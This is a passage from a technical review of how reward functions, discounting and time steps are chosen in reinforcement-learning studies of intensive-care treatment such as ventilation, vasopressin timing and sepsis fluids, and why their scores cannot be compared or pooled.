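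Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, object to survival as the main measure because it depends on the underlying disease and the patient's other illnesses. They prefer ventilator-free days, a common measure in clinical trials that combines survival with time off the ventilator during the first month. Their reward at each one-hour step is

r = (weighted share of measurements in range) − 1 + w × (ventilator-free days / length of the month)

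They subtract 1 so that a policy cannot gain by prolonging ventilation to collect more rewards for measurements in range. The first term covers seven measurements, and the three that concern blood oxygen carry half the weight. Even ventilator-free days have more than one definition. If a patient comes off the ventilator on day 5 and dies on day 20, some researchers count zero ventilator-free days, while Yousuf and colleagues count 15.

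They also found that a large survival reward can outweigh the other goals. When they combined the range reward with ±100 for survival, the Q-values had almost no correlation (0.04) with how well patients stayed in range. When they replaced the survival reward with ventilator-free days, the correlation was 0.37. The size of the survival reward probably explains much of this difference, since the range reward cannot exceed 1 per step.

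| Study | Rewarded or penalised during ventilation | Final reward | Which deaths count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues, 2017 | vital signs, readiness to come off, time on the ventilator | none | none |
| Peine and colleagues, 2021 | nothing | ±100 | within 90 days or in hospital |
| Kondrup and colleagues, 2022 | change in modified APACHE II | ±1 | within 90 days |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | oxygen saturation, blood pressure | +a or −a/2 | in hospital |
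| Yousuf and colleagues, 2025 | seven measurements, time, ventilator-free days | none | within 28 or 30 days, through ventilator-free days |

### Does a measurable target help?

Rewards based on target ranges can still differ, because studies set different ranges for the same measurement. For a ventilated patient with an oxygen saturation of 97 per cent and a mean blood pressure of 90 mm Hg, the reward used by Liu and colleagues gives credit for the oxygen and a penalty for the blood pressure. Yousuf and colleagues set the ranges at 88 to 96 per cent and 60 to 109 mm Hg, so their reward gives credit for the blood pressure but not the oxygen. Both groups had clinical reasons for their ranges.

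Heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, has a more direct target. Prasad and colleagues describe work by Nemati and colleagues (2016), who chose doses to keep clotting within a therapeutic range. *TECM* concerns the same drug but rewards a fall in the SOFA score. The score's only measure of clotting is the platelet count, so an excessive dose might go unpenalised until it harmed the patient in some other way. A clotting target shows whether the dose has had its intended effect on the blood, while a SOFA reward concerns the patient's recovery. It is uncertain whether achieving that effect helps patients with sepsis recover, because studies disagree about whether heparin benefits them.

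Liu, Qiao and Altinel (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Neurocritical and Neurosurgical Care*, give blood sugar control in diabetes as a case where the reward is easy to define. The usual target range is 70 to 180 mg/dL, and the simplest reward gives 1 for a reading in that range and 0 for any other. But this treats a reading of 65 the same as a reading of 40, which is far more dangerous. A risk function avoids the problem by making the penalty grow with the distance from a safe level. In a standard version by Kovatchev and colleagues, the risk of a reading g is

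risk(g) = 10 × {1.509 × [(ln g)^1.084 − 5.381]}²

The risk is about 0 at 112 mg/dL, 8 at both 70 and 180, and 22 at both 50 and 250. Dropping 20 mg/dL below the 70–180 range therefore carries the same risk as rising 70 mg/dL above it.

The two rewards can rank treatments differently. Suppose one treatment keeps glucose at 112 for 90 per cent of the time and lets it fall to 40 for the rest, while another keeps it at 112 for 80 per cent of the time and lets it rise to 200 for the rest. The first treatment has more time in range, at 90 per cent against 80, but the second has a lower average risk under the risk function, at 2.3 against 3.6.

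### Judging a policy by deaths

A drug's immediate purpose can be clear even when doctors disagree about when to start it. In septic shock, doctors usually add vasopressin when another vasopressor, norepinephrine, is not enough. Guidelines suggest doing so at a norepinephrine dose of about 0.25 to 0.50 µg per kg per minute, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*.

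In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to find a better rule for when to start vasopressin. The OVISS study covered 14,453 patients. The program learned from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and was validated on the rest, according to ESICM's *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025). According to a summary by Lesnick, the program recommended vasopressin for 87 per cent of patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31 per cent. It also recommended starting vasopressin at a lower median norepinephrine dose, 0.20 instead of 0.37.

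Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared deaths in hospital, which readers can interpret without knowing how the reward weighs its components. Treatment that matched the recommendations was associated with lower odds of death (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). But the study did not assign treatment at random, so patients whose treatment matched may have differed from the others in ways that the adjustment missed.

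*ABC'S of AI*, a guide to appraising such studies, calls the benefit in OVISS larger than expected and advises caution. It cites pooled trials of vasopressin-type drugs that found a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. Part of the gap comes from comparing an odds ratio with a relative risk. If 30 per cent of patients would otherwise die, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a relative risk of about 0.86. The trials also tested whether to give these drugs, while OVISS examined when to start one, and the guide notes some evidence that timing matters. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care specialist Natalie Achamallah said OVISS did not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

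The randomised trial VASSPR addresses the timing more directly. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes how the trial compares starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of 0.1 µg per kg per minute with starting it at 0.4 µg per kg per minute.

### What predicts disagreement

There are too few examples to establish a pattern, but rewards seem to differ most when the outcome comes late, when treatment has several goals and when no measurement has an accepted target.

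When the outcome comes late, researchers have more reason to add intermediate rewards, and they choose different ones. Peine and colleagues aimed at 90-day survival, as did Kondrup and colleagues, and their formulas differ only in scale and in the severity score. Early signs of a treatment's effect can also be misleading. Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* that a treatment with no immediate benefit may turn out better for the patient when combined with another.

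Each goal added to a reward needs a weight. In two studies of the anaesthetic propofol described by Prasad and colleagues, Moore and colleagues aimed only at a level of sedation, while Padmanabhan and colleagues also tried to control blood pressure and so had to balance the two. Liu, Qiao and Altinel describe a reward for HIV treatment that combines the amount of virus, the number of immune cells and the number of mutations. Frommeyer and colleagues list side effects, cost, convenience and quality of life as goals besides survival. None of the five ventilation rewards directly includes any of these four.

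Choosing a reward is easier when there is an accepted target. Prasad and colleagues report that, for anaemia in dialysis patients, Escandell-Montero and colleagues rewarded haemoglobin levels within a healthy range and discouraged abrupt changes. Ventilation has no comparable single measure of whether treatment is going well. Oxygen saturation is a natural candidate, but Liu and colleagues and Yousuf and colleagues chose ranges for it that overlap only between 94 and 96 per cent.

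## Why can scores from studies with different rewards not be compared or pooled?

A policy's score is an average return, so its units depend on the reward formula. If one study gives 1 for survival and another gives 100, a score of 0.8 in the first can mean the same as 80 in the second, and multiplying by 100 converts one to the other. Most published rewards differ in ways that multiplication can't correct, because the same policies can rank differently under them.

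### What changes the order of policies

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every patient's return and every policy's value by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Adding the same number to every step looks just as harmless. But patients' courses differ in length, and a long course collects the extra number more often than a short one. The table shows the negative SOFA reward without discounting, before and after adding 10 to each step:

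| Patient | Steps | SOFA score at each step | Return | Return with 10 added per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives after a longer stay | 5 | 4 | −20 | 30 |
| Dies early | 2 | 9 | −18 | 2 |
| Survives after a short stay | 2 | 4 | −8 | 12 |

Adding 10 to the reward at each step stops the early death from outscoring survival after a longer stay. But it also rewards longer stays in intensive care, so the patient who recovers in two steps now scores less than the patient who needs five, although their SOFA scores are the same. If every course had the same number of steps, the addition would raise all returns equally and their order would not change.

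Terminal rewards have a similar problem when there is discounting. Komorowski and colleagues gave +100 for survival and −100 for death, while Sun and Tang gave +100 and 0. Without discounting, these rewards rank policies identically, because adding 100 to the first and halving the result gives the second. With a discount factor of 0.99, they can rank policies differently. Suppose two policies each treat 100 patients, and all survivors leave after 13 steps. Policy A saves 80 patients, and the other 20 die after two steps. Policy B saves 79, and the other 21 die after 20 steps. With +100 and 0, A scores 70.2 and B scores 69.3. With +100 and −100, A scores 50.6 and B scores 52.1. Discounting shrinks late penalties, so B scores higher under the ±100 reward because its deaths come later, even though it saves one patient fewer.

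### When intermediate rewards are safe to add

Researchers usually add intermediate rewards to help the algorithm learn, without meaning to change the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when this is safe. The researcher first assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. It can be any function of the state, such as an estimate of how well the patient is doing. The reward for moving from state s to state s′ can then include the extra term

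F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

and every policy that was optimal before will still be optimal. This is called potential-based shaping.

The proof is easiest to see by adding up the extra terms over a course of T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the researcher sets the potential to zero at the end of the record, only −Φ(s₀) is left. That number depends on the patient's condition before the policy acts, so it is the same for every policy. Klassen (2016) notes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the theorem, that this holds for all policies, not just the best one. A nearly optimal policy therefore stays nearly optimal.

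Suppose a study gives a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, with no discounting. The potential is the expected terminal reward, 100 − 200p, where p is the patient's predicted risk of death. Suppose also that this risk is 40 per cent at the start, 30 per cent after one step and 25 per cent after two, and that the record ends after the third step.

| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Extra reward |
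|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | +20 |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| 3 | 50 | 0 | −50 |

The extra rewards add up to −20, the negative of the starting potential. The return is 80 if the patient survives and −120 if the patient dies, so the two returns still differ by 200. The algorithm gets early information about whether treatment is going well, and the last step takes the extra reward back. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* suggests using an estimated risk of death as the potential.

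Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of extra reward can lead to a worse policy in some environment, unless the researcher knows more about how that environment behaves. A reward that lacks the required form may still produce the right policy for sepsis, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Klassen illustrates the danger with a program that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998 to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near the starting point. With potential-based shaping, the penalty for riding away equals the reward for riding back, so a full circle adds nothing to the total. Researchers can test clinical rewards the same way by checking that, without discounting, the intermediate rewards add up to zero whenever a patient returns to an earlier condition.

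### Do clinical rewards meet the condition?

*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* finds that neither the SOFA-and-lactate reward of Raghu and colleagues nor the predicted-risk reward of Peng and colleagues has the required form. Some departures from that form matter much more than others, as working through the formulas shows.

In the SOFA-and-lactate reward, the term for the change in SOFA is close to potential-based shaping, because a rise of two points and a later fall of two points cancel. However, the formula does not reset the potential to zero at the end, so a patient whose final score is 2 instead of 10 keeps an extra reward of 1. This is small compared with the difference of 30 between survival and death. The penalty for an unchanged SOFA score is not potential-based shaping, because a patient whose score goes 6, 6, 6 loses 0.05 while a patient whose score goes 6,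 7, 6 loses nothing overall. This difference is also small.

The lactate term is the serious failure, because a sudden rise followed by a gradual fall to the original level can produce a net gain in reward. A policy may have no practical way to exploit this, since doctors cannot raise and lower lactate at will, but the formula still gives different total rewards to two routes to the same condition.

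The reward used by Peng and colleagues passes the test, since a rise and an equal fall in the log-odds of death cancel, but it is not added to a survival reward. The theorem concerns terms added to an existing reward, and proper shaping alone would give all policies the same value. Peng and colleagues' policies differ in value mainly because the formula does not reset the potential at the end, so the return depends on the last predicted risk. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* adds that this prediction depends on how clinicians treated the patients in the records, and the risk might be different under the new policy.

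Discounting can make a small departure from proper reward shaping have a large effect. Kondrup and colleagues rewarded falls in a severity score for ventilated patients and used a discount factor of 0.75. Proper shaping would multiply the new score by 0.75 before subtracting it from the old one. Their formula, with the sign they evidently intended, subtracts the whole new score. This adds a penalty at every step equal to a quarter of the patient's severity, measured as a share of the possible range. For a patient who stays halfway up the range for 18 steps, the penalties discounted to the start of the course total almost 0.5, while the reward for survival at the end adds less than 0.01.

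The negative SOFA reward does not meet the theorem's condition, because it penalizes every step even if the patient ends up where they began. Researchers who use it have chosen organ function as the goal, so the theorem does not imply that they will get the same policy as with a survival reward.

Meeting the condition does not make scores comparable either. In the worked example, shaping lowered a survivor's return from 100 to 80. Two studies could evaluate the same policy on the same patients, one with shaping and one without, and report different values for it.

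### The discount factor and the time step

Two studies that use the same reward formula can also rank treatments differently if their discount factors differ. Suppose one treatment keeps a patient's SOFA score at 6 for six steps, and another leaves it at 9 for two steps and then lowers it to 4 for the remaining four. Under the negative SOFA reward with a discount factor of 0.99, the second treatment scores higher, at −33.4 against −35.1. With a factor of 0.8, which one of the sepsis studies used, the later improvement counts for less and the first treatment scores higher, at −22.1 against −23.8.

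Discounting applies per step, so a researcher who shortens the steps but keeps the same discount factor makes the policy more short-sighted, perhaps unintentionally. A factor of 0.99 per four-hour step is equivalent to about 0.9975 per one-hour step.

Sun and Tang ran the first systematic comparison of step lengths for sepsis. They divided the same 18,377 intensive care stays into steps of one, two, four and eight hours, and trained policies at each length with a reward of +100 for survival. They then scored policies trained at one step length on records divided at another. If a policy's steps were longer than those of the records, they repeated its dose in each of the shorter steps. If its steps were shorter, they assumed it would repeat its first dose and combined the repeated doses into one for the longer step.

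The table gives their estimates for the policies trained with a fixed model of clinicians' behaviour, the more stable of the two kinds they tested. They chose the policy for each cell separately. Each score is the estimated percentage of patients who survive, and the clinicians' score was 94.1.

| Length of steps in the test records | Trained on 1-hour steps | Trained on 2-hour steps | Trained on 4-hour steps | Trained on 8-hour steps |
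|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 | 93.3 |
| 2 hours | 93.5 | 95.2 | 91.4 | 91.8 |
| 4 hours | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| 8 hours | 94.1 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.1 |

Training on four-hour steps ranks first on the one-hour records and last on the two-hour records, although the reward never changed. Much of this change in ranking may be noise. The score of 97.6 has a 95 per cent interval from 94.0 to 99.4 and an effective sample size of only 26, from a test set of roughly 2,750 stays. At the cohort's death rate of 5.9 per cent, 26 patients would include one or two deaths. Shorter steps reduce the effective sample size further, because they give the policy more chances to disagree with the clinicians.

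Sun and Tang conclude that policies trained on one-hour and two-hour steps performed best overall. But they used a training discount factor of 0.99 for every step length, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more frequent decisions from that of heavier discounting.

### Does it help to report the improvement over clinicians?

Many studies report how far a policy's score exceeds the clinicians' score on the same records. This seems to remove the problem of units, since both scores use the same reward. Suppose that 80 per cent of patients survive under the clinicians and 85 per cent would survive under the new policy. Without discounting, four survival rewards describe this improvement as follows:

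| Reward for survival / death | Clinicians | New policy | Difference | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +100 / −100 | 60 | 70 | 10 | 17% |
| +15 / −15 | 9 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 17% |
| +100 / 0 | 80 | 85 | 5 | 6% |
| 0 / −100 | −20 | −15 | 5 | 25% |

Subtracting the clinicians' score removes anything that the reward adds equally to both policies, including the effect of proper shaping, but leaves the scale. Dividing by that score removes only the scale. Dividing the difference by the largest possible improvement would remove both here, giving 25 per cent in every row, but this depends on survival being the only thing that earns reward. With the SOFA-and-lactate reward, one policy could reach 25 per cent by lowering lactate and another by saving lives.

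The clinician baseline also differs between studies. In Sun and Tang's cohort, 5.9 per cent of patients died, so a perfect policy could improve survival by at most 5.9 percentage points. In the cohort that Gottesman and colleagues used, 21 per cent died, so the possible improvement is more than three times as large. A larger improvement may therefore reflect a sicker cohort.

The comparison also favours the learned policy, because the clinicians had never seen the formula and had other aims as well.

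Errors in off-policy evaluation can make even a random policy look better than clinicians. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* discusses a study by Cheng and colleagues on when to order blood tests, in which the reward favoured tests that provided new information. Their estimator often scored random policies above the clinicians. One random policy ordered a test only 1 per cent of the time, but its estimated information gain was higher than that of the clinicians, who tested more often. The likely cause is that a poor model of how often clinicians ordered tests distorted the estimator's weights.

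### Can a return be converted into a death rate?

Researchers can also translate returns into mortality, which has the same meaning in every study that counts deaths over the same period. If the only reward is +100 for survival or −100 for death, and there is no discounting, the death rate is exactly (100 − V) / 200, where V is the policy's value. A value of 75 therefore means that 12.5 per cent of patients die. With intermediate rewards or discounting, one return can correspond to many death rates, so researchers have estimated the relationship from data on past patients.

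In 2017, Weng and colleagues used learned values to estimate mortality in a study of blood sugar targets for patients with sepsis. According to Liu and colleagues' 2020 review, they estimated a value for each pair of patient state and blood sugar target, then grouped the pairs from their test records by value. They calculated the share of pairs in each group that belonged to patients who died, and found lower mortality in groups with higher values. They then simulated courses of illness under the learned policy, averaged the values and found the corresponding death rate. This gave an estimated 90-day mortality of 24.7 per cent, compared with an actual 31 per cent.

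Liu and colleagues used a similar method in their 2024 ventilator study, where the reward combines survival with oxygen and blood pressure targets. They sorted the clinicians' expected returns into bins, calculated the death rate in each, and used the resulting curve to convert the learned policy's return into an estimated death rate. In the eICU database, which covers many American hospitals, they estimated a hospital mortality of 12.1 per cent for the policy and reported 14.3 per cent for the clinicians. In MIMIC-IV, the figures were 29.1 and 30.6 per cent.

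This method assumes that raising a patient's return through treatment lowers the risk of death as much as the curve suggests. But the curve compares different patients, and those with high returns were often less ill to begin with. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* raises this objection to a study of heparin doses, in which returns were highest when the clinicians' doses matched the policy's. Milder cases could have produced this pattern even if the policy's doses were no better.

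Converting average returns into death rates can produce large errors. Suppose half the patients are mildly ill, with an average return of 20 and a death rate of 5 per cent, and the other half are severely ill, with an average return of 5 and a death rate of 40 per cent. A straight line between these points converts the overall average return of 12.5 into a death rate of 22.5 per cent, which is correct. Now suppose a new policy improves everyone's oxygen readings, which adds 3 to every return but prevents no deaths. The average return rises to 15.5, which the line converts into a death rate of 15.5 per cent. That is seven fewer deaths per 100 patients, although the true death rate is still 22.5 per cent.

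This error could affect the ventilator study because its reward includes oxygen and blood pressure. In eICU, the estimated share of time within the oxygen target was 47.8 per cent under the clinicians and 58.7 per cent under the policy. This difference would raise the policy's return even if survival stayed the same. It is unclear how much of the estimated fall in mortality came from this difference.

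The study's own figures are another reason for caution. It reports hospital mortality of 18.2 per cent for the eICU patients, but uses 14.3 per cent for the clinicians' treatment in the comparison. This gap of 3.9 percentage points is larger than the reported improvement of 2.2 points. A policy that picked ventilator settings at random had an estimated mortality of 15.2 per cent, less than one point worse than the clinicians, and kept patients within both targets for slightly more of the time than the clinicians did. It is hard to believe that random settings would do so little harm, so the method probably doesn't measure the effect of treatment well.

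The stated precision is also implausible, because an estimate for a policy that nobody has used should be less certain than a direct count of deaths. Liu and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval of 12.07 to 12.13 per cent for the policy's mortality in eICU. A direct count among all 21,595 patients that found the same rate would have given a wider interval, about 11.7 to 12.5 per cent.

Liu and colleagues warn in their review that estimated mortality may differ from actual mortality because it comes from simulated clinical courses. Oberst and Sontag demonstrated this in 2019 in a simulated sepsis environment, where they could run the policy and observe the results. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* describes how they hid patients' blood sugar and diabetes status from the learning algorithm. Three evaluation methods gave the resulting policy a high value, but it performed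 poorly when they ran it. In one case, it stopped treating a patient whose visible measurements were normal but whose blood sugar was dangerously low. Converting the policy's estimated value into a death rate would have made the result easier to read, but no more accurate.

Some studies avoid using returns by plotting mortality against the difference between the recommended and actual treatment. Mortality is often lowest where the two match, as it was in the ventilator study. But *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* reports that Gottesman and colleagues could get a similar curve for a policy of never giving treatment. Patients who received little treatment were usually less ill, so they died less often, and their treatment was also closest to what that policy recommended.

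### What reviewers found

Reviewers have repeatedly been unable to combine these studies. In *Data-driven decision support for individualised cardiovascular resuscitation in sepsis*, Catling, Nagendran and colleagues (2023) examined 26 reinforcement-learning studies of fluids and vasopressors. They judged that the studies' performance could not be compared directly because the studies differed in their algorithms, states, actions, rewards and performance measures. This was a favourable case for comparison, since all 26 studies addressed the same treatment decision and 22 used a version of the MIMIC database.

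In *Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?* (2024), Otten, Jagesar and colleagues set out to combine the effects of reinforcement-learning policies in a meta-analysis. They included 18 journal articles and 18 conference papers on intensive care. Every article reported that reinforcement learning outperformed clinicians, and every comparison used past records. Otten and colleagues rated the risk of bias as high in every article, mainly because of how the researchers had evaluated their policies, and found no study that demonstrated better outcomes for patients.

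Counting the studies that favour reinforcement learning reveals little about whether the policies would help patients, even when all the studies agree, because most do not test their policies independently. They train a policy to maximise a reward and then compare it with clinicians on a similar measure. Researchers may also be less likely to publish a policy that performs worse than clinicians. A run of favourable results is therefore likely even if the policies would not help patients.

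Frommeyer and colleagues reviewed 46 studies from across medicine and summarised the results in words, because the designs, aims and outcome measures were too varied for a meta-analysis. They quote a 97.81 per cent survival rate for a sepsis policy, a 117 per cent improvement in single-step reward for herbal prescriptions, and 87.5 per cent agreement with clinicians in head and neck cancer, among other results. An average of these numbers would be meaningless because they measure different things. Zhao also considers pooled estimates inappropriate, because outcomes vary and few studies have tested a policy on new patients.

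Counts of how many studies use each type of reward are scarce. Liu and colleagues found that two of the 21 studies they reviewed learned the reward from data, while most of the others designed it in advance from clinical practice and protocols. Catling and colleagues write that many of their 26 studies rewarded outcomes such as survival at 30 or 90 days. They cite six of these, and three that used shorter-term measures such as changes in the SOFA score. These citations are examples, so they do not show how common each type is.

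### Would a common reward be enough?

Even if every study used the same reward, their patients would still differ. The 13 sepsis studies that Sun and Tang tabulate started from the same database but used different rules for including patients, and their cohorts ranged from about 5,400 to 20,900 patients. Catling and colleagues found several definitions of sepsis in a wider set of 73 studies, which included systems that only make predictions. Thirty-four of the 73 studies used a definition based on the Sepsis-3 criteria, 14 used diagnostic codes from hospital records, and 13 defined sepsis as infection with signs of inflammation.

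Such choices matter even in the prediction studies, which have no reward. Eight of them tried to predict septic shock from MIMIC-III. Depending on the inclusion rules, they found between 25 and 4,786 episodes of shock in the same database, and they made their predictions from 15 minutes to 48 hours ahead. Catling and colleagues concluded that comparing their accuracy would not be meaningful.

Many of the studies use the same data, which creates another problem for pooling. A standard meta-analysis treats each study as a separate sample of patients, but 15 of the 21 studies in Liu and colleagues' review used MIMIC-II or MIMIC-III, so many of their patients must be the same people. Pooling these studies would count the same deaths several times and make the result look more certain than it is. Even with identical rewards, ten studies of MIMIC-III would provide much less independent evidence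 than ten studies from different hospitals.

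## Does changing the reward change the treatment that is recommended?

Scores earned under different rewards have no common scale, but doses can be compared directly. Researchers can therefore train one policy for each reward on the same patients and compare the recommended doses. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) did this for sepsis in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* and found that the doses changed substantially with the reward, and also with several technical choices unrelated to the goal of treatment.

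### One change at a time

Lu and colleagues used MIMIC-III records of 7,956 sepsis patients from 2008 to 2012, covering up to 72 hours in intensive care. They used a dueling double deep Q-network, which estimates Q-values with a neural network and, unlike batch-constrained Q-learning, has no rule to keep it close to clinicians' doses. They built a baseline version, then varied the reward, whether the patient's state included earlier treatment, the length of a time step, the type of network that summarises the patient's history, and the random starting point of training.

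The baseline reward followed Peng and colleagues in rewarding each fall in the log-odds of predicted death, here from one hour to the next. The alternatives looked much further ahead and scored a patient's course as follows:

- if the patient lived at least a year, U = ln[1 + (24 − final SOFA score) / C]
- if the patient died sooner, U = ln[1 + days survived / 365]

The final SOFA score is the one at the end of the stay. The constant C sets how much organ function counts relative to survival time. The formula gives these values:

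| Patient | C = 1 | C = 10 | C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives a year, final SOFA 4 | 3.04 | 1.10 | 0.18 |
| Lives a year, final SOFA 12 | 2.56 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Dies after six months | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Dies after 30 days | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The policies trained with long-term rewards all recommended high fluid doses more often than the baseline policy did. At C = 100, the policy recommended the top fluid level 40 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for the baseline policy and 10 per cent for clinicians. It must therefore have disagreed with the baseline policy at 27 per cent or more of the time points. The recommended doses also varied considerably with C.

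The 40 per cent figure needs some caution because the printed reward formula does not match Lu and colleagues' description of it. They write that only survival time matters when C is large, but at C = 100 the formula scores a patient who dies after six months higher than one who lives. Any death between about day 88 and the end of the year scores higher than survival with a perfect SOFA score. If the team trained on the formula as printed, this policy learned from a reward that few doctors would accept. However, high fluid doses became more frequent at every value of C they tried, so the general finding does not depend on the 40 per cent figure.

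Lu and colleagues also changed some details of training and model selection along with the reward. They stopped training after 15,000 steps in the reward experiment, to prevent overfitting, and after 100,000 in their other experiments. They trained each version five times and kept the best run, which they normally chose with a doubly robust estimate. That estimate was not feasible for the long-term rewards, so they chose those runs by Q-value.

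The policies trained on long-term rewards varied more between the five runs, which Lu and colleagues take as a possible sign that these rewards are harder to optimise. The experiment therefore cannot show whether these policies recommended more fluid because a long-term goal favours it or because the algorithm learned less reliably from a distant outcome.

### Why compare doses instead of returns?

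Lu and colleagues compared how often each of their policies recommended each of the 25 treatments. They reasoned that large differences between policies, or between a policy and clinicians, would be a reason for scepticism. They avoided ranking the policies by estimated return because the estimators can be biased and highly variable.

Their estimates support that decision. Runs of the baseline that differed only in their random starting point had similar estimated values but recommended noticeably different vasopressor doses, so the estimates were no basis for choosing among them. The version with the highest estimated value in the study, an average of 9.8 against 2.9 for the baseline, recommended the maximum dose of both fluid and vasopressors most of the time, which no clinician would do. The two values may not be on exactly the same scale, because the predicted risk of death depended partly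 on the network.

Comparing dose frequencies can't establish that two policies agree, although it can reveal that they differ. The frequencies add up recommendations over all patients and hours, so two policies could have identical totals while giving the high doses to different patients.

### The reward beside the other choices

The table shows how often each version recommended treatment. A dash marks a value that the paper shows only as a shade in a heat map.

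| Version | Any vasopressor | Top vasopressor level | Any fluid | Top fluid level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, one-hour steps | 16% | 4% | 40% | 10% |
| Baseline | 60% | 16% | 32% | 13% |
| Long-term reward, C = 100 | — | — | — | 40% |
| Earlier treatment left out of the state | 100% | 13% | 100% | 38% |
| Four-hour steps | 71% or 83% | 14% or 12% | 68% or 26% | 32% or 10% |
| Different type of network | 77% | 17% | 39% | 8% |
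| Baseline, five random starts | 52–73% | 8–23% | 25–39% | 6–14% |

The row for four-hour steps has two figures because Lu and colleagues tested them with both types of network. Their text and their table of doses appear to swap the two networks' results, but in both, one network moved towards high fluid doses and the other towards high vasopressor doses. Part of the change occurs because a longer step is more likely to contain some treatment. The share of steps in which clinicians gave a vasopressor also rose, from 16 to 26 per cent.

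The random starts show how much variation to expect by chance. The type of network made no clear difference to the top fluid level, because its 8 per cent is within the range for the random starts. The results with the long-term reward and without treatment history are far outside that range, and the two changes had about equal effects on high fluid doses. But leaving out treatment history had the more extreme effect overall, because the policy then recommended vasopressors at every time point.

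Lu and colleagues explain the effect of treatment history. A patient who has already had a lot of fluid gains less from more of it, is more likely to do badly, and is less likely to receive another dose. If the algorithm can't see the earlier fluid, the patients who receive a dose look healthier than those who don't, and the algorithm attributes the difference to the dose. All three earlier sepsis studies that used this kind of algorithm left out treatment history. Two of them, by Raghu and colleagues and by Peng and colleagues, also used different rewards, so a reader who compared their recommended doses could easily mistake an effect of the state for an effect of the reward.

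The effect of the reward has no such explanation, and there is no ground truth for judging which policy is better. Lu and colleagues state that their aim was to measure robustness, not to find the best settings. Agreement with clinicians is only a rough guide, since a learned policy is meant to improve on current practice. Some recommendations do look clinically wrong. Among patients with a SOFA score below 5, the baseline policy recommended vasopressors at least five times as often as clinicians gave them, while for the sickest patients it rarely recommended the maximum doses that clinicians commonly used. These recommendations came from a policy trained with the short-term reward, so avoiding long-term rewards would not be enough to make the doses sensible.

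Lu and colleagues suggest looking for recommendations that stay the same under many settings and asking clinicians to examine those. They also propose testing the settings in realistic simulations, where researchers could measure each policy's true value.

### Where do aggressive doses come from?

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) looked for the causes of odd recommendations in individual cases. They rebuilt the AI Clinician from its public code on 20,090 admissions, keeping its reward for 90-day survival. They then used the model to simulate patients' courses under its own policy and compared these with the patients' medical records.

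One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Clinicians most often gave patients in her state about 30 mL of fluid over four hours, just enough to keep the drip open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 mL and a moderate vasopressor dose, which would probably have raised her risk of fluid in the lungs. In some simulations she left intensive care within four hours of receiving the vasopressor, although doctors would normally wean a patient off it and watch for problems first.

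Ji and colleagues link the high doses to small samples. In the training data, only six patients in this state had received the recommended treatment, and all six survived. Of the 161 who received the usual treatment, 148 (92 per cent) survived. The algorithm does not account for sample size, so it recommended the treatment with the perfect survival record. Yet if both treatments had a 92 per cent survival rate, all six patients would survive about 60 per cent of the time.

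Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states in which clinicians had most rarely given the treatment the policy recommended. On average, clinicians had given that treatment about six times per state and the most common treatment 155 times. The most common treatment included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended one in 87, often at a large dose.

The timing of the reward caused a different problem by making the AI Clinician's model predict that patients leave intensive care too soon. The records stop after 20 four-hour steps, and patients still in intensive care then receive their +100 or −100 as if their stay had ended. The model doesn't track how much time has passed, so it can't learn that these endings happen only at step 20 and instead spreads them over earlier steps.

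Among real stays that ended in discharge and survival, 4.9 per cent ended with the patient on a vasopressor, compared with 52.8 per cent of the simulated ones. Ji and colleagues suggest that the cut-off contributed to this difference, along with the four-hour steps, which record a drug as present even if doctors stopped it early in the step. The timing of the reward thus distorted the model's predictions of what follows treatment, but the evidence suggests that the high doses themselves resulted from small samples. Ji and colleagues did not retrain the policy with another reward, so they could not measure how the choice of reward affected doses.

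They do mention a wrong reward as something to investigate. Their second patient had advanced lung cancer and died after he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care. The doctors may already have been aiming for comfort during the recorded stay, while the policy was optimized for survival.

Small samples could also explain some of what Lu and colleagues saw. One-year survival depends on much besides a single dose, so a few patients who survive for other reasons can distort what an algorithm learns more easily when the reward is one-year survival than when it is the next hour's change in risk. Neither study tested this explanation.

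### Rewards built from sepsis criteria

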